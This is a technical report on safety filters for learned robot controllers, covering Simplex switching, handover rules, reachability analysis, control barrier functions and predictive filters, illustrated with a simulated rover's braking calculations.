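# Safety filters for learned controllers, and whether offline learning can move online safely

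## What is a safety filter, and why put one around a learned controller?

A safety filter is software between a controller and the machine it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes and changes or replaces any that could lead to an accident. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run time assurance, and the controller can be a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network. The neural network is the difficult case because a learned controller gets its behaviour from data, and nobody has fully verified what it will do in every situation.

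Learned controllers can be very good at tasks such as drone racing and four-legged walking (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*), but it is hard to show that they are safe. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites this threshold to explain why autonomous control has been slow to enter service. One aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so test flights alone cannot show that a controller meets the threshold. The alternative is a mathematical proof about the network itself. Programs that attempt such proofs are improving, but *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that even the best cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear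 motion of real autonomous machines. With a safety filter, engineers leave the controller unproven and try to prove something about the layer around it.

### States, actions and a small rover

Control engineers describe a machine and its surroundings as a dynamical system. In discrete time it has the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

where k counts the control steps. The state x(k) is the list of numbers that suffices to predict what happens next, such as positions and speeds. The action u(k) is whatever the controller can set at that step, for instance a motor torque or a dose of insulin, within the limits of the hardware. The disturbance d(k) stands for everything that the model leaves open: wind, a worn motor, errors in the model itself. The function f turns the three into the next state.

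A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state, u(k) = π(x(k)). Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. This procedure does not rule out accidents. A designer can penalize a collision by 100 points, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained policy may still collide if more reward lies beyond the obstacle, or if the learner's estimates of future reward extrapolate badly.

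*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) includes a simulated rover that illustrates these terms. The rover is a disc of 10 cm radius that drives to a target among round obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, it can accelerate or brake at up to 1.6 m/s², and its controller picks a new action every 0.1 seconds. If the rover drives in a straight line towards a single obstacle, the state is the gap s and the speed v, and the action is the acceleration. A vehicle that brakes at rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. Braking as hard as it can from full speed, the rover travels 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m and stops in half a second, or five control steps.

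### Why "no crash yet" is not safety

The failure set F contains the states that the system must never enter. For the rover, these are the states in which the gap has closed. Some states outside F are also unsafe, because failure has become unavoidable. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone has not hit anything, so its state lies outside F, but no available action will prevent the crash. The same is true of the rover at full speed 0.15 m from the obstacle. A safe set therefore contains only states from which some controller can keep the system out of F for ever.

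"For ever" is an awkward thing to check, since no program can look through infinitely many steps. Control theory gets round this with a property called control invariance. A set Ω is control invariant if some policy π leads from every state in Ω to another state in Ω:

f(x, π(x), d) ∈ Ω for every x in Ω and every disturbance d under consideration.

If Ω also shares no state with F, it is a safe set. A system that starts in Ω can remain there for one step and so, by induction, forever. A filter given such a set therefore only has to check whether a proposed action leads to a next state in Ω.

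For the rover, let the margin m = s − v²/(2a) be the part of the gap that would remain after a full stop. If the rover brakes fully for a time t, the gap and the remaining braking distance both shrink by vt − at²/2, so the margin stays constant. Full braking therefore keeps the rover in the set of states with m > 0, which makes that set control invariant. Suppose the rover is 0.3 m from the obstacle at full speed and its learned controller proposes to hold that speed for another step. The rover would cover 0.08 m and end up 0.22 m away, which is more than the 0.2 m it needs to stop, so the filter can allow the action. Holding speed for one more step after that would leave only 0.14 m, so the filter has to reject that action and brake fully, which stops the rover 2 cm from the obstacle.

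It is easy to find a safe set but hard to find a large one. All the states in which a robot stands still, clear of any obstacle, form a safe set, but a robot confined to it can't do anything useful. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap to merge into. The maximal safe set, written Ω*, contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe, and computing or approximating it is a large subject. A particular fallback controller can usually keep the system safe from only some of these states. At full speed and 0.15 m from an obstacle, the braking rover cannot stop in time, while a rover that could also swerve might get round the obstacle if it is narrow. A state is called recoverable if the fallback controller actually on board can keep the system safe from there.

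### How strong a guarantee?

Engineers use the word "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. The strictest, the robust guarantee, requires x(k) ∉ F at every step k, for every sequence of disturbances from a bounded set D. This makes the filter more cautious. If the rover's brakes might deliver anything between 1.2 and 1.6 m/s², the filter must assume 1.2, which increases the stopping distance at full speed from 0.2 m to about 0.27 m.

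A probabilistic guarantee replaces the bounded set with a probability distribution over disturbances and requires

P(x(k) ∉ F for all k) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here failures may happen with probability up to δ even when every modelling assumption is correct. Hsu and colleagues find this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worrying for a car, because extreme events are rare and a statistical assessment can easily miss them. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) applies the probability condition to each time step separately, which is a much weaker guarantee than the formula above. If the rover's 36,000 steps per hour were independent, a violation probability of one in a million per step would add up to about 3.5% per hour.

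Research on safe reinforcement learning has relied heavily on something weaker still, the constrained Markov decision process. In this formulation the learner maximises expected reward subject to

E[ Σ c(x(k), u(k)) ] ≤ b

where c measures safety violations and b is a budget. The constraint limits an average. With a cost of 1 per collision and a budget of 0.1 per run, a rover that hits something in one run out of ten satisfies it completely. Averaging can hide trouble within a single run too. As *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) observes, low costs early on can offset high expected costs later, so a policy may meet its budget and still behave unacceptably after certain histories. Only in the limiting case of a zero budget, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, point out, does the formulation come back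 to forbidding failure outright.

The average also depends on how others behave around the robot. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four-legged robots play a touchdown game against a human. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. An attacker trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method that approximately enforces a cost budget, ran into the human. Wu and colleagues note that a policy can keep to its budget against the opponents it trained with and exceed it against a new one. A person playing to win is a harsher test than most robots face, but even people who mean no harm can shift the average by behaving differently.

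Budgets suit quantities that matter in total, such as energy use. Schoellig and colleagues also note that strict constraints can be infeasible or far too conservative when uncertainty is large. For collisions, though, a limit on each run is much better than a limit on the average.

Even the robust guarantee holds only under stated conditions, which together make up the operating domain. Developers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system was designed for, such as the roads, weather and times of day. A guarantee only establishes the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failure, as Hsu and colleagues reply to critics who object that formal guarantees pursue an impossible absolute safety. For the rover of Phan and colleagues, the obstacles must stand still, the brakes must perform as modelled, and no obstacle may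 protrude by more than 1 cm into the blind spot between two neighbouring distance sensors. The guarantee does not apply among moving people, even if the rover never hits anyone. The 2026 survey *Towards Safe World Models* accordingly argues that formal, bounded-disturbance and purely experimental assurances should not share one unqualified safety label.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention

Safety filters differ in their mathematics, but Hsu and colleagues show that they have the same three parts. A monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe. A trusted fallback controller, simpler than the learned one, can keep the system safe if it takes over early enough. An intervention rule determines what happens when the monitor rejects an action; it may hand control to the fallback or change the action as little as necessary.

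Safety depends heavily on switching to the fallback early enough. In the artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues also studied, the fallback turns off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so the monitor has to catch an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

The guarantee holds because the monitor passes an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe from whatever state follows. The fallback is therefore still available at the next step, whatever the learned controller then proposes, though it may never need to run. Hsu and colleagues prove that a system starting in a state that passes this check stays out of the failure set under every possible task policy, as long as disturbances stay within D.

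How much performance does this cost? In the ideal case, none. Let U_s(x) be the set of actions that keep the next state inside the maximal safe set Ω* under every disturbance in D. Hsu and colleagues call a filter φ perfect, or least restrictive, if it meets two conditions:

- φ(x, u) lies in U_s(x) wherever U_s(x) is not empty
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u already lies in U_s(x)

Such a filter blocks every unsafe action and no others. The best safe policy uses only safe actions, which pass through unchanged, so a learner behind the filter can do as well as one that has to handle safety itself. It cannot do better, because the filter lets only safe actions through. The learner can therefore optimise performance while the filter enforces safety, and different teams can design the two separately.

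The margin check above is the perfect filter for the rover on its straight line. Hsu and colleagues concede that nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots of practical interest, so real filters use smaller safe sets and sometimes block harmless actions. Separating the filter from the controller is still useful because, as Hobbs and colleagues stress, proving the filter does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the controller. They add that a filter does not replace having some confidence in the controller to begin with.

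### Learning before use and learning in use

In offline learning, engineers train the controller on data collected beforehand or in simulation and freeze it before use. In online learning, the controller or its model keeps changing with new data while the system operates. Many authors call reinforcement learning "online" whenever the learner can try out actions, even in a simulator, but in this report, training a controller in a simulator and then freezing it counts as offline learning.

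A frozen controller is easier to examine, but it may meet situations that its data covered poorly (distribution shift). Control theory faced a similar choice long before neural networks. As Brunke and colleagues describe it, robust control fixes one controller for all disturbances within given bounds, while adaptive control adjusts parameters during operation. Adaptive control usually requires knowing the mathematical form of the uncertainty in advance, and it tends to overfit to the latest observations. Learning methods could relax the need to know that form, but they also require exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Coros and Krause, 2026) treats safe exploration as a key requirement for learning outside controlled settings. Schoellig and colleagues still list continual online learning that preserves guarantees as a direction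 for future work.

A controller trained on fixed data can keep learning in operation without breaking its safety limits if the assumptions of the theorem about filters hold. The theorem covers every policy, including one that changes at each step, but it takes the model f, the disturbance set D and the fallback's abilities as given. Engineers have to settle these from limited data before the system starts work. If they are too optimistic, the filter can pass an action that ends in an accident. Too much caution keeps the learner out of states where it could improve, and some of the data that would justify more freedom can come only from operating closer to the safety limits.

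## When does the filter take over, and when does it hand control back?

One of the most popular designs for a safety filter, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to replace software on machines that had to keep running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories and defence systems that kept outdated programs because a faulty update could stop production or cause an accident. The standard safeguard was to run a program on several computers and use the majority output. This created what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new version, however good it is, but if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

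Simplex avoids the paradox by allowing the two versions to produce different outputs. A trusted controller stays in place and takes over only when the new one is about to break a safety requirement. The new controller first runs alongside the old one, with its output monitored but unused, and gets control once that output has settled. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it was running. People could insert any bug, and the balancing could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour deposition process used in making semiconductors.

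Sha explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers who have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify can run the fast one, check in a single pass that the list is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. A control command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one, but the monitor can still check where it would take the system. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others.

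### From proposal to takeover

At every control step, the learned controller proposes an action u_L and the monitor predicts the state that would follow. If that state lies in R, the set of recoverable states, the action goes to the motors. If not, the fallback's action u_B goes there instead:

u = u_L if f(x, u_L) ∈ R, and u = u_B otherwise.

A monitor that waited until the system had left R would switch too late.

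The rover of Phan and colleagues needs 0.2 m to brake from its full speed of 0.8 m/s. It must also stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle, and the rule allows another 0.01 m for parts of an obstacle that the sensors might miss. A state with gap s and speed v is therefore recoverable if

s ≥ 0.2 + 0.01 + v²/(2 × 1.6),

which comes to 0.41 m at full speed. The rover covers 0.08 m in a time step of 0.1 seconds, so if the learned controller wants to hold full speed, the monitor switches once the gap falls below about 0.49 m. From a gap of 0.52 m, for example, the monitor allows one more step at full speed. Then the fallback brakes, and the rover stops 0.24 m from the obstacle.

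Some designers replace the prediction with a margin. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a filter for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. To find out where the fallback could recover, they simulated it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, over a million runs in total. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. They subtracted 0.05 m, the furthest the robot can move in one control period, and had the fallback take over as soon as the current state fell outside the tighter limit. In simulation, a deliberately undertrained controller strayed up to 2.75 m on a square track by itself and up to 0.94 m with the filter. The filtered robot met the 1 m requirement but exceeded 0.681 m because the track had sharper corners than the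 random paths, so the earlier simulations had missed the worst case.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, left out the prediction without adding a margin. They balanced a real pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. Their monitor computes an index xᵀPx from the angles and speeds. They fitted the matrix P so that the fallback should be able to recover whenever the index is below 1, and the fallback takes over when the index reaches 1. As they acknowledge, one bad action could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. They accepted this because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and it never happened in their experiments. This is reasonable for a pendulum in a laboratory, but the proof depends on the prediction they left out. Even in a simple simulation of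 a point mass under full acceleration, when Hobbs and colleagues applied a switching filter, the braking path broke the safety constraint, and they suggest adding a buffer.

A filter can also take over too early. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with a second set of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. An instructor who did all the driving would be safe, but the student would never drive. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, attribute much of the excess caution to the filter's test, which often checks only whether a backup manoeuvre is feasible, not whether the learned controller could have continued safely. For example, a filter that can only brake will stop the rover even when the learned controller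 is about to steer round a narrow obstacle.

### Handing control back

Phan and colleagues recount that in the original Simplex, a rejected controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. That makes sense for a software upgrade, where a rejected action probably means a bug. A learned controller may make one bad proposal in an unusual situation and be useful again seconds later, so many newer filters return control automatically.

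If the filter simply reverses the takeover rule and hands control back as soon as the learned controller's next action is recoverable, control can switch rapidly between the learned controller and the fallback. Engineers call this chattering, and it makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators. For example, suppose the rover has stopped 0.24 m from the obstacle and the learned controller still commands it to drive straight ahead. One step of full acceleration would leave the rover 0.23 m away at 0.16 m/s, which is recoverable, so the learned controller would regain control. A second step would leave it 0.21 m away at 0.32 m/s, where it would need 0.24 m, so the fallback would have to take over again at once.

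Phan and colleagues therefore hand control back only when the nearest obstacle in any direction is at least

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 m

away. Even if the rover then heads for the obstacle at full speed, it can take five steps before the monitor has to intervene. The stricter rule isn't what prevents collisions, since the monitor goes on checking every action after the handover. It does guarantee the learned controller half a second of uninterrupted control. For some machines there is a further reason to wait: according to Jäger and colleagues, alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each of them would stabilise it alone.

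An artificial pancreas has no convenient distance to measure, so Phan and colleagues simulate the learned controller ten steps ahead and return control if it would not trigger another takeover in that time. Nesti and colleagues wait until the pendulum's index has dropped from 1 to 0.1. Because the index is quadratic, the pendulum has to come back to within about a third of the distance from perfect balance to the takeover boundary. The delivery robot's fallback uses a timer and keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it took to bring the robot back to its path from any accepted starting state.

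Waiting reduces performance. A fully trained controller drove the delivery robot round the square track at an average of 0.73 m/s by itself, though it strayed up to 1.38 m. With the filter it averaged 0.49 m/s, the same as the fallback alone, so the learned controller added no speed on this track. On a gently curving track the filter made almost no difference. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs and then held control for an average of about 16 seconds per run.

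*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) combines both ways of returning control. The first filter can switch back and forth freely. If it proves insufficient, or an operator wants to investigate odd behaviour, a second filter locks in the fallback until a specified condition holds. A spacecraft approaching another can wait on an elliptical path around it that needs no fuel.

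### Replace, adjust or blend

A filter that rejects an action does not have to hand over control completely. If the rover is at full speed with a gap of 0.44 m and the learned controller proposes holding that speed, a filter that replaces the action brakes at the full 1.6 m/s². A filter that changes the action as little as possible brakes at about 0.96 m/s², just enough to keep the next state recoverable. A filter that averages the two controllers' actions brakes at 0.8 m/s², which is too little.

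Replacement needs the least computing. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did the heavy analysis before the robot started work. The switching decision then took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The proof is also comparatively simple, because only one controller acts at a time and the fallback's behaviour is known in advance. The drawback is that the output can change suddenly when control switches. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, describe a pacemaker whose two controllers set different heart rates, where a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute can make the patient dizzy.

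A minimal-change filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step. In the form given by Dunlap and colleagues, it looks for the action u that minimises

‖u − u_L‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here h is a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set, ḣ is its rate of change, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but has to stop shrinking when it reaches zero. For the rover, h is the gap minus both the 0.21 m allowance and the braking distance. With α(h) = 4h, the filter intervenes earlier but more smoothly than a replacing filter. A rover at full speed starts to brake gently at a gap of 0.61 m, whereas a replacing filter does nothing until 0.49 m and then brakes as hard as it can.

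If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, a computer can solve this problem quickly. For other systems, Jäger and colleagues (2026) warn that it is hard to guarantee an answer within the control period, and that conflicting constraints or actuator limits may leave no answer at all. Actuator limits also make it hard to construct a suitable h. A filter that changes the action as little as possible can still chatter, because near the boundary of the safe set, small fluctuations in the state can repeatedly turn a constraint on and off. Simple cases don't require optimisation. Nesti and colleagues also built a corridor rover that caps its speed at 1.5 m/s, and then at 1 m/s as it gets closer to an obstacle. If the requested speed is too high, the cap is the nearest permitted speed, so the filter can apply it directly.

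Blending uses a weight σ(x) that rises from 0 to 1 as danger approaches:

u = (1 − σ(x)) u_L + σ(x) u_B.

Blending takes little compute once σ is known, and it avoids sudden jumps. It is also the hardest of the three methods to prove safe, because the mixture is a new controller that nobody has verified. If one controller steers left round an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. At a gap of 0.44 m, the rover's fallback would need a weight of at least 0.6. A designer can ensure safety by raising σ early, but this gives up some of the learned controller's performance. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained the weights for a model car by reinforcement learning, and the car left its track 60% less often than under the neural network alone. They recommend the method only for soft constraints, which a system may break with a penalty. Replacement or minimal change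 is better for avoiding collisions.

### Deadlock

A filter can keep a system safe and still leave it stuck. If the rover's fallback could only brake, the rover would stop 0.24 m from the obstacle and stay there, because the return rule requires a distance of 0.81 m. Phan and colleagues' fallback instead picks a random safe direction after stopping, turns, and drives until either the return rule is met or another obstacle forces it to stop and try again. Once back in control, the learned controller may head straight for the same obstacle, which is one reason they retrain it after a takeover.

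Tight spaces remain a problem. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a wall is always closer than 0.81 m, so the learned controller would not regain control until the rover had left the corridor. Nesti and colleagues had a similar problem in a corridor about 2 m wide. They kept the side thresholds small because more cautious ones would have triggered many needless stops, and they relied on the neural network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s to make the small thresholds acceptable. When their rover makes a safety stop, a human has to acknowledge it before the learned controller can continue, which reliably resolves a deadlock as long as someone is there.

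Blending can also cause deadlock. The two controllers' control inputs may cancel out, so the system settles in a state where neither controller alone would have left it.

### What needs a proof

The proof has to cover the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic between them, but not the learned controller, its training data or the software that runs it. Sha also requires the computer to prevent faults in the unverified part from corrupting the trusted part, and to always run the trusted part on time.

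Nesti and colleagues met these requirements by running two isolated systems on one chip. The pendulum's neural network runs under Linux and has no direct access to the sensors or the motor. The monitor and the fallback run under a small real-time operating system, and the monitor also checks whether the network's latest output has arrived in time. This check matters because the slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the network took 3.98 milliseconds, nearly the whole 4-millisecond control period. In a test on the corridor rover, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The filter capped the excessive speeds near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

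The fallback is often the weakest part of the safety argument. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and correct switching logic. They argue that the safety guarantee is lost if nobody checks that assumption. Checking it is difficult because the proof has to hold for unlimited time, and approximation errors build up. These errors usually make the set of states proven recoverable too small, which causes needless takeovers. Their filter therefore keeps extending the proof during operation. Whenever it blocks an action, it analyses the state the action would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback is safe from there, it allows the action next time.

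## How is the set of safe states found?

The rover's safe set comes directly from the formula for braking distance. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers have to compute the safe set or find a way to work without it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set, usually before the machine starts work. A control barrier function describes a safe set, often a smaller one, with a formula that somebody has to find. A predictive safety filter plans an escape at every control step instead of using an explicit description of the set. For systems with a finite number of states, engineers can also generate a filter, usually called a shield, from rules written in temporal logic. The rover examples below still require the rover to stay 0.2 m from the obstacle but drop the 0.01 m allowance for its sensors.

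### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The method starts from a margin function g(x), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the rover, g = s − 0.2. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will have at any future time if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible:

V(x) = max_π min_d min_{k ≥ 0} g(x(k)).

The maximal safe set Ω* therefore consists of all states with V(x) ≥ 0.

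*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the calculation as a game. One player chooses the control, and the other chooses the disturbance and may respond to the first player at every instant. A guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds against disturbances that don't react to the control, such as wind. In the paper's example of two aircraft, the failure set contains the states in which the aircraft are less than five miles apart. The first aircraft's steering is the control and the second's is the disturbance, so a state is safe only if the first aircraft can stay at least five miles from the second however the second one flies.

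To compute V, engineers work backwards from a time horizon H. In the discrete-time form that Hsu and colleagues give, the recursion is

V_H(x) = g(x)

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }.

The outer minimum ensures that a good margin later on cannot cancel a failure now.

At its full speed of 0.8 m/s and 0.5 m from the obstacle, the rover has a present margin of 0.3 m. In the next step it covers 0.072 m even under full braking, so looking one step ahead lowers the value to 0.228 m. Looking two, three, four and five steps ahead lowers it to 0.172, 0.132, 0.108 and 0.1 m. By then the rover has stopped, so looking further ahead changes nothing. The result agrees with the formula V = s − 0.2 − v²/(2a), where a is the full braking rate of 1.6 m/s². If the brakes might deliver anything between 1.2 and 1.6 m/s², the minimum over d occurs at 1.2, and the value drops to about 0.03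 m.

In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. For an unlimited horizon it reads

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) },

where f now gives the rate of change of the state. At every state, either the present margin is already the smallest the system will have, or best play on both sides keeps V constant. The first holds for a rover at rest, the second for a moving rover under full braking.

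Once V is known, the filter follows directly:

u = u_L if V(f(x, u_L, d)) ≥ 0 for every d in D, and u = π*(x) otherwise.

The fallback π*(x) is the action that maximises the worst-case value of the next state, so the calculation gives both the safe set and the best possible fallback. Holding full speed for one step from 0.5 m leaves a value of 0.02 m, so the filter allows it. From 0.45 m the same action would leave −0.03 m, so the rover has to brake. This filter is, up to numerical error, the perfect filter from the start of the report.

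V becomes harder to compute as the number of state variables grows, because a computer stores it on a grid of states and each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, the rover's gap and speed need 10,000 points, but six variables need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A drone has twelve, which describe its position, its orientation and their rates of change. Bansal and colleagues describe ways round the problem for systems with a suitable structure. For example, if engineers can split six variables into two groups of three and analyse them separately, they need two million points instead of a trillion.

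The calculation also used to take minutes or hours, so engineers ran it once and stored the result. If the wind or the obstacles later changed, the stored set could be wrong. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, made the calculation fast enough to repeat while the robot is moving. On one graphics processor, they solved a pursuit problem with three state variables 112 times a second and one with four variables 61 times a second. The larger problem had 31 grid points per variable, or about a million points. Six variables at that resolution would need 961 times as many points, so a solution that now takes 16 milliseconds would take at least 15 seconds. Small systems can therefore update their safe sets as conditions change, but the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

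Stopping the standard recursion early is also unsafe. The recursion starts by treating every state outside the failure set as safe and then removes the unsafe ones, so an unfinished result can still include unsafe states. At full speed and a gap of 0.35 m, the rover cannot stop in time, yet after two steps that state's value is still +0.022 m. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a small set already known to be safe. Each round can only enlarge this set, and engineers can stop after any round and still have a valid safe set. For the rover, the initial set could be all states at rest at least 0.2 m from the obstacle. One round adds speeds up to 0.16 m/s, and five rounds reach full speed.

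### Control barrier functions

Engineers call the safety margin h(x) in the previous section's minimal-change filter a control barrier function. Its safe set contains the states where h is at least zero. The idea goes back to a theorem Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that a system stays in such a set exactly when h never decreases on the boundary. A filter that relied on this alone could leave the controller's actions unchanged until the state reached the boundary, then change them abruptly. The minimal-change filter acts earlier because its constraint, ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)), limits how fast h may fall throughout the set. For h to be a control barrier function, every state in the set must have at least one available action that satisfies this constraint.

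It's easy to see why this keeps the system safe when α(h) = γh for some constant γ > 0. The derivative of h·e^(γt) is (ḣ + γh)·e^(γt), which the condition makes non-negative. The product therefore never decreases, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

The margin can shrink towards zero but never cross it.

In many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly, ẋ = p(x) + G(x)u. The constraint then becomes

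∇h(x)·(p(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

which is linear in u. Since the filter minimises the quadratic expression ‖u − u_L‖² within the actuator limits, it only has to solve a quadratic program. Geometrically, the constraint cuts the space of actions along a flat plane. The filter leaves an action on the allowed side alone and moves any other action to the nearest allowed point.

For the rover, ṡ = −v and v̇ = u. With h = s − 0.2 − v²/(2a), the rate of change is ḣ = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

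u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At a gap of 0.5 m and full speed, h is 0.1 m. With γ = 2, the limit is 1.6 × (0.2/0.8 − 1) = −1.2 m/s², so the rover must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more. At a gap of 1.1 m and the same speed, h is 0.7 m and the filter would allow acceleration of up to 1.2 m/s², although the rover is already at its top speed and cannot go faster.

The constant γ determines how early the filter acts:

| γ | Gap at which a rover at full speed must start to brake | Least braking at a gap of 0.5 m |
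|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.8 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| 4 | 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 8 | 0.5 m | none |

The rover brakes later and harder as γ increases. The certified set is the same in every row, but the filter allows different actions inside it. At 0.5 m, the perfect filter lets the rover hold full speed for another step, while the barrier filter with γ = 2 requires three quarters of its braking power. A barrier filter can therefore be restrictive even when its safe set is as large as possible.

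When the controller acts in steps, γ has an upper limit. Hsu and colleagues show that α(h) must stay below h divided by the length of a step. The rover's steps last 0.1 seconds, so γ must be below 10. With γ = 20, a rover at full speed could keep going at a gap of 0.45 m. One step later the gap would be 0.37 m, less than the 0.4 m it needs to stop with the required clearance.

The rover's program always has a solution inside the safe set. Since h is at least zero there, the limit on u is never below −a, so full braking satisfies it. This works because h includes the braking distance. The more obvious choice, h = s − 0.2, fails because its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the action. *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common pitfall.

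One repair is a high-order barrier function, which applies the condition repeatedly until the action appears in it. For the rover, the first application gives a new function ψ = γ₁(s − 0.2) − v, and the second limits how fast ψ may fall. This still does not account for braking strength. With γ₁ = 4, a gap of 0.4 m and full speed, ψ is zero and the condition requires braking at 3.2 m/s². The rover can brake at only half that rate, 1.6 m/s², which would be just enough to keep it safe.

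Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a cart is following the rover closely, and a second barrier function forbids the rover to brake harder than 0.8 m/s². At a gap of 0.5 m with γ = 2, the constraint for the obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 1.2 m/s². The rover can satisfy either constraint alone, but not both at once.

Zhao and colleagues review several remedies. A designer can add a slack variable, which lets the program break a constraint by a penalised amount. This is reasonable for comfort or speed constraints, but relaxing the collision constraint gives up the safety guarantee. Retuning γ sometimes helps, but it can't fully resolve a conflict between several barriers or with the actuator limits. A more dependable remedy is to build the safe set around a backup controller that respects those limits, so at least one permitted action always exists.

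The hardest step is usually finding h. Engineers can check the condition by hand for simple systems, and for polynomial equations of motion a computer can search for a suitable polynomial. Wabersich and colleagues consider a general method an open problem, especially when actuators have limits. Wherever the value function V is smooth, it is a valid barrier function, and the rover's h is exactly its V. But computing V again requires a grid, which is impractical for larger systems. In discrete time, the constraint involves h(f(x, u)), and He and colleagues point out that this usually makes the optimization problem nonconvex for nonlinear systems. A solver may then be slow or settle on a poor solution.

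### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set, called the terminal safe set S_f, and checks at every step whether the system can still reach it. For the rover, S_f can be all states at rest at least 0.2 m from the obstacle. The filter looks for a sequence of N actions that solves

minimise ‖u_0 − u_L‖²

subject to

- x_0 = x(k) and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)
- x_i outside F and u_i within the actuator limits for i = 0, …, N − 1
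- x_N in S_f.

The filter applies only the first action, u_0, and solves the problem again at the next step. If a safe plan can begin with the learned controller's proposed action, the filter applies that action unchanged (u_0 = u_L). The machine may never enter the terminal set, because the filter replaces each plan before the machine finishes carrying it out.

A solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Suppose the filter has found the actions u_0, …, u_{N−1}, which lead through the states x_1, …, x_N, with x_N in S_f. After the first action the system is at x_1, and the remaining actions would still take it to x_N. Because S_f is control invariant, some further action ū keeps the system inside it, so u_1, …, u_{N−1}, ū is a valid plan for the next step. The filter may find a better plan, but this one is always available. By induction, a filter that can solve the problem at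 the start can solve it at every later step. If the solver runs out of time, the machine can follow the plan left over from the previous step.

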